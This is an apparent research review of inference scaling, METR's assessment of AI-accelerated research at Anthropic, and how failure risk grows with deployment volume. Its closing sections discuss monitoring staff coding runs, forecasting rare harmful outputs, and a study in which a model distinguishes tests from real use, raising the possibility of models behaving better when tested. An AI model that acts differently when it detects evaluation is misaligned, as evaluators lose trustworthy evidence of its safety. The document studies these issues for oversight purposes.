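Because success rises only with the logarithm of the tokens used, longer runs are poor value for routine work but affordable for a single important problem. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the trend continued, reaching 55% would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Even at the per-token price of AISI's most expensive run, that would cost about $1,500.

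In July 2026 AISI followed up with *More compute, more capability*, which covered more subjects. Its time horizons are stricter than METR's because they give the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, rather than 50%.

| Test | Change in token budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks, best current models | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 |
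| AISI's cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Software engineering (two benchmarks) | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Maths and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
| HealthBench, a medical benchmark | Beyond the usual budget | No gain |

AISI found that agents need more tokens for longer tasks: thousands for a job that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's job, and billions for a week's job. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model that seems unable to do them may only have run out of tokens. No model broke into one of AISI's simulated networks, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

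Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. Among models released over the previous year, progress on AISI's cyber tasks looked about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If this continues, a test with a fixed token cap will miss more of what models can do with each generation.

Results on software tasks are less consistent. METR found that quadrupling the token budget of Anthropic's Claude Code barely changed its score, whereas AISI saw clear gains on two software benchmarks. Part of the difference may come from the starting point. METR's original time-horizon study set its limits high enough for success rates to level off, and an evaluator who starts there should expect little further gain. A plateau can also be an artefact of the test, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Extra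 tokens may not help if the test allows only one submission or gives the agent no way to check its work.

### METR's November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models can now complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. This task length, called the time horizon, was about an hour in March 2025. METR added longer and harder tasks to its suite for this update and found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

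This growth comes from newer models, so it doesn't show what one model gains by running for longer. Inference scaling probably accounts for some of it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found that models trained to reason at length brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI couldn't separate the effect of inference compute from that of reinforcement learning, because companies scaled up both within the same few months.

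The trend in time horizons is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however it was calculated. The horizons depend on how long each task takes a person, and people differ a lot. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

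It is also unclear how well such figures carry over to work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates built on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Benchmark tasks have clear goals and a way to score the result, while much real work has neither. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of ordinary staff work, though it provides little evidence about company tasks that do resemble benchmarks.

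### Ord's argument about governance

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined what inference scaling means for rules based on training compute. He observed that much larger pre-training runs had begun to bring only modest practical gains, while companies were getting better results by using more compute at inference. Earlier work at Epoch AI had suggested that 10 times more inference compute can help as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training.

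Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the EU and California thresholds. With 10,000 times more inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is above both. The example assumes that a tenfold increase in inference compute has the same effect as about 5.6 times more training compute, near the middle of Epoch AI's range. At the bottom of the range, each tenfold increase is equivalent to only 3 times more training compute, so four of them are equivalent to 3^4, or 81, times more. The model would then perform like one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well over the EU's threshold but just short of California's.

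A company couldn't use this much inference compute on every task. As Ord notes, if each task takes 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks. That would soften the immediate impact of a powerful new model, and it makes stolen weights less useful to a thief who wants to run the model at scale. The exception is someone who needs very good answers to only a few questions, such as how to make a biological weapon, and can devote a lot of compute to them. Much internal use is similar, since a company can reserve the most compute for the few problems it cares about most.

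Ord also considered what happens when a company uses inference compute to train the next model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. A neural network suggested moves, a search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, and DeepMind then trained the network to reproduce the stronger moves the search found. Repeating this cycle for 40 days produced a system with an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network rated 3,055, so the difference of more than 2,000 points came entirely from inference compute spent on fixed weights.

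Ord was unsure whether the same cycle would work for language models, and noted that no company had yet shown that it did. If it did work, a company could make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing. The inference compute used in training would count towards the EU threshold, but on Ord's reading that threshold brings oversight only once the company puts the model on the EU market.

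There are good replies to the argument about thresholds, some of them from Ord. Large models also benefit from inference scaling, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones with a lot of training compute. Inference scaling also tends to hit plateaus that more compute can't overcome without new engineering. AISI's later results strengthen this reply, because newer models gained more from a bigger budget and the gap between generations widened. METR also sees some reason to think that new models reach scores an earlier model could hardly have reached with any budget. A small model with an enormous budget may therefore catch up with last year's best models on some tasks but still fall further behind the newest ones.

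One option in Ord's report is to add a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use large inference budgets. Another is to regulate by measured capability, with tests that assume a large budget. Ord thought the EU's law already allowed for this and California's didn't. He didn't conclude that regulators should abandon thresholds.

### Nine hundred and fifty agents

In September 2026 Anthropic described a search in which about 950 Claude agents went through DNA databases for 21 hours, looking for unusual proteins. They found an enzyme system with repeated sequences like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. A search on this scale would be hard to arrange with people. It took about 20,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person works in ten years, though an hour of an agent's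 work isn't equal to an hour of a biologist's.

Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this account. In Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), he called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

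Anthropic hasn't published enough for outsiders to settle this, and the answer affects what the case shows about inference scaling. Agents can easily divide a database among themselves, so more copies speed up the search. Deciding which oddities are worth a closer look is harder. If people did that part, the 950 agents supplied labour under human direction, though they would still have done in a day what might take a small team years.

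The industry's capacity to run AI agents is growing quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates for Epoch AI that the world's chips could run 4.6 times as much agent work in mid-2026 as a year earlier, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. Most of the difference comes from newer chips, which run agents more efficiently. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, but three years at this pace would make up for the hundredfold cost per task that Ord considered. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models.

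### Why a developer can outspend an evaluator

To measure how often a model succeeds across many tasks, an outside evaluator has to run each task several times. At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks cost $10,000 for one model. With a billion tokens per attempt, they would cost at least 20 times more. A developer that wants one problem solved can spend the whole sum on that problem and stop at the first success. If each $10 attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a success costs $1,000 on average, which is very little for a result worth millions.

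AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster releases leave evaluators less time to run them. Evaluators also have reasons to keep token budgets low. AISI found that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a time horizon. The cap kept the test useful for comparing models, but the results understated what the models could do.

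The developer faces none of these limits during months of internal use. It runs the model on its own or rented chips without paying the list price, and it can see which attempts are making progress and spend more on those. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and OpenAI published a curve showing how the chance of success changed with the amount of inference compute used. Everyday spending is rising as well. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at public prices. Doubling every month would mean about an eightfold increase in three months.

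The supply of chips limits how long a company can run a model and in how many copies. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A chip running an internal agent can't also serve a paying customer or train the next model, so a company will use its largest compute budgets only where it expects a large return.

### Where more computing stops helping

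More spending helps most when the agent can check for itself whether it has succeeded, as with an exploit that either opens the server or fails. AISI thinks the gains may be weaker where feedback is missing, late or unreliable, and its flat result on HealthBench is consistent with that.

METR's November update included tasks that are hard to score, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on such tasks, but repeated attempts are of little use for them. Even if one AI-designed evaluation in a hundred were excellent, METR's staff would have to read about a hundred to find it, and their reading time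 would soon cost more than the tokens.

A longer run doesn't necessarily supply the missing judgement either. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined an AI research exercise in which agents used almost 13 million tokens, mostly on operational work and writing a manuscript, with little sign of a sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. They used this single exercise to demonstrate their software for reading transcripts, so we can't tell from it how common the pattern is.

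METR describes a "tortoise-hare" pattern on most current tasks, in which agents do better than humans on small budgets, but humans keep improving for longer and do better on large ones. METR expects that this could change, and AISI's cyber results suggest that it has already begun to for some tasks, since agents in those tests were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Engineers at an AI company can measure within hours whether a code change speeds up training, and a thousand agents can try a thousand changes. But the engineers may need months to learn whether a new research direction was worth pursuing, and running more copies of the model won't shorten that wait by much.

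## Using existing models to speed up AI research

An AI company can use a finished model to help build the next one. The improvement then appears in the new model, often months later, whereas better scaffolds and bigger token budgets improve the results of the model that uses them. In the most thorough outside study so far, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the speed-up. But Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress.

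### How a model helps build its successor

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages by how much of the work AI did. At first, people wrote all the code. From 2023 they copied short snippets from chatbots into their text editors. In 2025 agents began to write and edit whole files. They now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

Suppose a researcher thinks a different mix of training data would help. An agent writes the code, starts a small training run, fixes whatever crashes and reports the result. If the new mix looks better, the team repeats the test with a larger model, because some changes that help a small model do nothing for a big one. Changes that still help are used in the next full training run. Other agents prepare material for that run, such as worked solutions, practice tasks and the software that grades them. Once the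 new model is ready, the company uses it for this work in place of the old one.

Agents can be useful for AI research even when they make mistakes. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, points out that experiments are usually fairly small and self-contained, and that unreliable code isn't catastrophic for much of AI research. One drawback is that, more often than before, nobody fully understands how a piece of code works, not even the AI that wrote it.

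Anthropic has sometimes called the resulting improvements "compute multipliers", because each one lets the same training compute produce a more capable model. If two changes each make training 20% more efficient, the next model performs like one trained with 1.44 times as much compute. Neither change adds to any model's training compute. Such changes are a large part of why it keeps getting cheaper to train a model to a given level of capability.

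If AI did every step of the research, including choosing what to try, that would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable but might arrive before most institutions are ready.

### What code counts and staff surveys measure

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic warned that this increase was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

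Kwa (2026) argued in a note for METR that the figure still implies a large effect. If a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under standard economic models. In a simple model of this kind, research output is proportional to code output raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is one third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the research. The weak point is the assumption about quality, because an agent can easily produce long-winded code, or code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

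Surveying staff has not worked much better. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its employees used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of the work.

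A later survey suggested that Claude Mythos Preview made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. By October 2026 the reported figure had risen to about twelve times, based on informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

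Even an accurate survey wouldn't show how much faster models are improving, which is the main question. A researcher who writes code twelve times faster doesn't necessarily produce better models even twice as fast, so someone has to measure the models to find out.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the process in detail. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development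 amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited the study while preparing to sell shares to the public.

The team saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, along with the date each became available to most employees. With these dates, an outsider can place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

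Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR could share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on something it couldn't show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the statement that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table lists what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

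Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. METR had some independence, since it controlled its own methods and conclusions and publicly criticised an earlier Anthropic report. It also disclosed that one team member was offered a job by Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But a careful reader of the redacted evidence could still have reached a different view. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

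### Reading the pace from a capability index

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones score near 100%. The index combines many benchmarks on one scale with a method called item response theory, originally developed for school and psychological tests. Each model gets an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and the expected result depends on the gap between them. In a common form,

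expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

where k sets how sharply results change as ability passes difficulty. A statistical program chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. A model doesn't have to take every test, because the tests it does take place it on the scale.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for a speed-up, an analyst plots the models' scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a break point. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration is 1.9.

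METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, or roughly two years of its former progress in one year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Much of that spread comes from assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Index points have no natural size, so whether ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten near the bottom depends on the model of difficulty, and so does the conclusion about whether progress has sped up.

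When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists METR's two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the speed-up is probably an illusion. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make ordinary progress afterwards look fast.

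Including newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the old pace before and after. The internal models make a lasting change in pace look more likely.

After considering the redacted evidence as well as the index, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate may not hold for less well-specified tasks, because the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers.

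Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lost some confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvement. The private version was closer to METR's later view. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

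### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which rules out the simplest explanation for the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

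If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, then Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. On those figures, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6, which is a large effect but smaller than the headline figure. Because the 80% is itself a guess about an uncertain number, we can say little more than that AI probably helped a lot.

Interviews gave METR some idea of how AI speeds up research. In one that Brinsa describes, a researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run. With AI's help, the researcher said, staff now tested far more ideas. In this account, AI makes people faster, but people still decide what is worth doing. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs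 of life".

Reasoning models are another possible cause, since they seemed to drive the acceleration that Epoch AI found on three of four measures of capability. Their arrival alone can't explain METR's result, because OpenAI introduced the first one in September 2024, well inside METR's baseline period. But a company's progress could have sped up later if it moved more of its training compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, even if its total training compute kept growing at the same rate. METR saw data on both kinds of training, but outsiders can't tell what the data showed.

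### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) tried to work out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and saw only its public version. The essay describes the baseline as the previous twelve months, whereas METR's covered about nineteen, but this does not affect the calculation, which depends only on the doubling.

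The first assumption is that capability depends on methods and computing multiplied together:

effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute

Suppose better methods and more computing each contributed one unit of progress a year. Doubling progress means four units a year instead of two. Computing still contributes one, because it isn't growing any faster, so methods have to improve three times as fast to contribute the other three. If methods had instead provided two-thirds of all progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the likely range at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

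The second assumption concerns how researchers find better methods. They need labour to think of ideas and code them, and they need computing to test them. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics, and gives the two inputs equal weight:

pace of new methods ∝ √labour × √experiment compute

If AI changes only the labour, doubling the pace takes 4 (2²) times as much labour and tripling it takes 9 (3²) times as much, which gives the range of 4 to 9.

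The third assumption is that good ideas get harder to find. In the past, hiring and growing computing budgets made up for that. A company that moves faster uses up the easy ideas sooner, while its human workforce grows at about the old rate, so AI has to provide an ever larger boost to hold the new pace. Since Anthropic had already kept up the faster pace for several months, Cotra concluded that the boost might now be around 10, but called this very uncertain.

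Cotra compares a tenfold boost of this kind to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. It differs from having ten times as many staff, because a team of ten has to coordinate and rarely gets ten times as much valuable work done as one person.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table below applies the first two assumptions to other values for the overall pace, with methods supplying between half and two-thirds of past progress. It omits the third assumption, which would raise every figure in the last column.

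| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of new methods | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (METR, all developers) | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.6 times (AI's part of METR's 1.9) | 1.9 to 2.2 times | 3.6 to 4.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Giving labour and experiments equal weight is a convenient guess. If labour had two-thirds of the weight, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would fall to about 3 to 5. If it had one-third, the range would rise to 8 to 27. Cotra notes that a boost of 10 agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold figure that Anthropic's staff reported. This agreement is weak support, because the staff's figure comes from an emoji poll and Cotra's could easily be three times larger or smaller.

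The calculation also can't show that AI caused the doubling, because it starts from the doubling and derives the labour speed-up that would explain it. A sceptic could use the same formula to argue that, since a tenfold speed-up is implausible, METR must have overestimated either the acceleration or AI's share of it.

Cotra's larger worry is that the process compounds. Faster researchers produce better models, which make researchers faster still, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. That would require each improvement to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that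 finding. Forecasters have also recently underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind also tracks its progress with an internal capability index, and it published a different result in October 2026, the month of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and its index had risen at a steady rate. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

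AI wrote most of the production code at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but only one company's index bent upwards, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up progress. A more useful figure may be the share of code changes that still needed a human to steer or contribute, which was about 88% at Google DeepMind. If most changes need a person, the time people have for that work limits how fast the whole process can go.

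About six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, gave a different view in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements don't necessarily conflict. AI could be doing a lot of the work while total progress stays on its earlier trend, if ideas have become harder to find and AI is making up the difference. The situation may also have changed during the autumn. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, even one that outsiders can't check.

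The two companies may be getting different amounts of help from AI. *My picture of the present in AI* expected Anthropic to get a larger engineering speed-up than OpenAI, and OpenAI a substantially larger one than Google DeepMind. The two indexes also differ, and METR's results show that the answer can vary a lot between reasonable ways of analysing the same index. Together, the two reports show at most that AI had probably begun to speed up progress at one leading developer by late 2026, and perhaps not yet at another.

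### Chips and judgement as limits

Writing the code is only one stage of an experiment. Suppose a project takes ten days, of which the researcher spends five coding, three waiting for a training run and two deciding what the result means. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half days, and research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if they make it a thousand times faster, research can't go more than twice as fast, because the waiting and interpretation still take five days.

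Researchers can shorten the wait by running several experiments at once, but then they run out of chips. A company that can code ten times as many ideas can't test ten times as many at the same scale unless it takes computing away from customers or the next big training run. The equal weights in Cotra's formula partly account for this, but under the formula more labour always helps, however scarce chips are. If each useful experiment needs a fixed amount of computing, then beyond some point faster researchers only add to the number of experiments waiting for chips.

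A company can make up for a shortage of compute by choosing its experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (2026) with eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Opus 5.5 drew the conclusions. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task from 24 recruited experts, and that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

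In Cotra's formula, using experiments 2.3 times as efficiently has the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips to run them. The labour speed-up needed to explain doubled progress then falls from 4 to 9 times to 1.7 to 3.9 times, which is much easier to believe. This assumes that Anthropic lets its models choose experiments and that the gain carries over to its own research. The recruited experts were also working on unfamiliar assigned tasks, whereas the company's researchers have spent years on their problems and know which ideas have failed.

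Choosing the next experiment is a narrower skill than choosing a research direction. In November, METR's staff rejected evaluation designs from models that were very good at coding. Newsroom America describes one likely reason for the gap between the models' coding and their evaluation design: reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer at once, and it is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with a new research direction.

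There is evidence that neither limit is an absolute barrier, but that both still slow research. Models already use experimental compute better than recruited experts on small tasks. They seem much further from replacing the people who decide what a lab should work on, but a company can speed up its research considerably without replacing them.

### Using one model for longer or replacing it with a better one

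Research can speed up during a year of internal use because the company learns to get more out of the model it has or because it switches to a better one. METR's index doesn't separate these causes. Each point on the plot is a different model, so the slope shows how fast Anthropic produced better models, but not whether any one of them contributed more to research in its sixth month of use than in its first.

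During the year METR studied, Anthropic moved its staff to a series of new models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, while its engineers kept improving their tools and getting used to working with agents. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes a rise in the engineering speed-up, from 1.4 to 1.6 times, to better models, better tooling and people adapting. Tooling can improve and people can adapt while a model's weights stay fixed, but the essay doesn't estimate how much of the rise came from each of the three causes.

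*TasteVal* gives clearer evidence for the value of a better model. The coding agent stayed the same, so the gains came from the model that designed the experiments, and newer models designed them better than older ones. Nobody has published an equally clean test of the other effect, getting more out of a fixed model. Researchers have improved fixed models a great deal by rebuilding their scaffolds, but they measured the gains on benchmarks, not by how fast a company's research went.

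A company could run that test without much trouble by giving similar research projects to similar teams in a model's first and sixth months, with the weights unchanged, and recording the time and computing power each team needed. Comparing their results with those of a third group that used a newer model would separate the two effects. Anthropic already records when each model becomes available to most employees, so it knows when each period of use began.

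Even a model that never gets better at research adds more the longer a company uses it. If the model makes progress 1.6 times as fast, the company achieves in six months what would have taken 9.6 months without AI. If the company switches after three months to a better model that makes progress twice as fast as it would be without AI, the six-month total rises to 10.8 months of progress. Of that 4.8-month gain, 3.6 months come from having the first model's level of help for the whole period, and 1.2 months come from the replacement.

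The replacement matters more if each new model also arrives sooner and helps more than the last. Cotra worries about this compounding. METR's figures fit that pattern, but we can't tell from one year of data at one company whether progress is compounding or sped up once and then held steady.

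## How the chance of harm grows with the amount of use

A company that keeps using the same model gives it more chances to do harm, even if the model never improves. A developer that runs agents around the clock can complete more tasks in a day than its testers tried before launch. The risk per task may also change as staff get used to the model and give it longer jobs.

### What a clean test record rules out

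Suppose a company runs a new model on 10,000 test tasks and sees no serious failures. If each task fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than that. In general,

highest plausible failure rate after n clean tests ≈ 3 ÷ n

At 100,000 tasks a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to establish that.

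A company would probably notice 30 serious failures a day. A failure that happens once in ten million tasks is harder to detect, because 10,000 tests have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it. The formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that such a failure happens at least once during use.

| Time in use, at 100,000 tasks a day | Tasks completed | Chance of at least one failure |
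|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000 | 1% |
| 30 days | 3 million | 26% |
| 90 days | 9 million | 59% |
| 1 year | 36.5 million | 97% |

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in ten million, the company would need 30 million tests without a failure, which is as many tasks as it gives the model in 300 days. Unlike a limit on risk per task, which is the same in busy and quiet months, a limit on risk per month would have to account for the number of tasks.

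These volumes are realistic. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its staff's coding runs over five months, or more than 100,000 a day. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered the highest-level alert. If the total was 30 million runs, the rule above puts the rate of the worst failures below about one in ten million, provided the monitor would have recognised one. OpenAI said the monitor had caught every incident that employees reported separately, which is better evidence that it catches failures people notice than that it catches failures they would miss.

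The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked one of OpenAI's models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. For every kind of traditional test, the model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 10,000 clean results are weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

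Finally, the formula assumes that failures are independent, but copies of a model share weaknesses, so one unusual situation can cause hundreds of failures at once. Even if the average number of failures is the same, simultaneous failures are usually harder to contain than the same number of isolated mistakes.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, the Quebec research institute Mila and the University of California, Berkeley looked for a way to learn more from a small test. Safe answers don't prove that a query is safe, because a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply the next time. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given bad behaviour. A tester can estimate this by sending the same query many times. For a specific harmful answer,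 the tester can calculate the chance more quickly, without ever seeing the answer, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method looks only at those. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory, which deals with rare maximums, suggests that for large n

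−log(−log Q(n)) = a × log n + b

where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set and then extended it to much larger numbers of queries.

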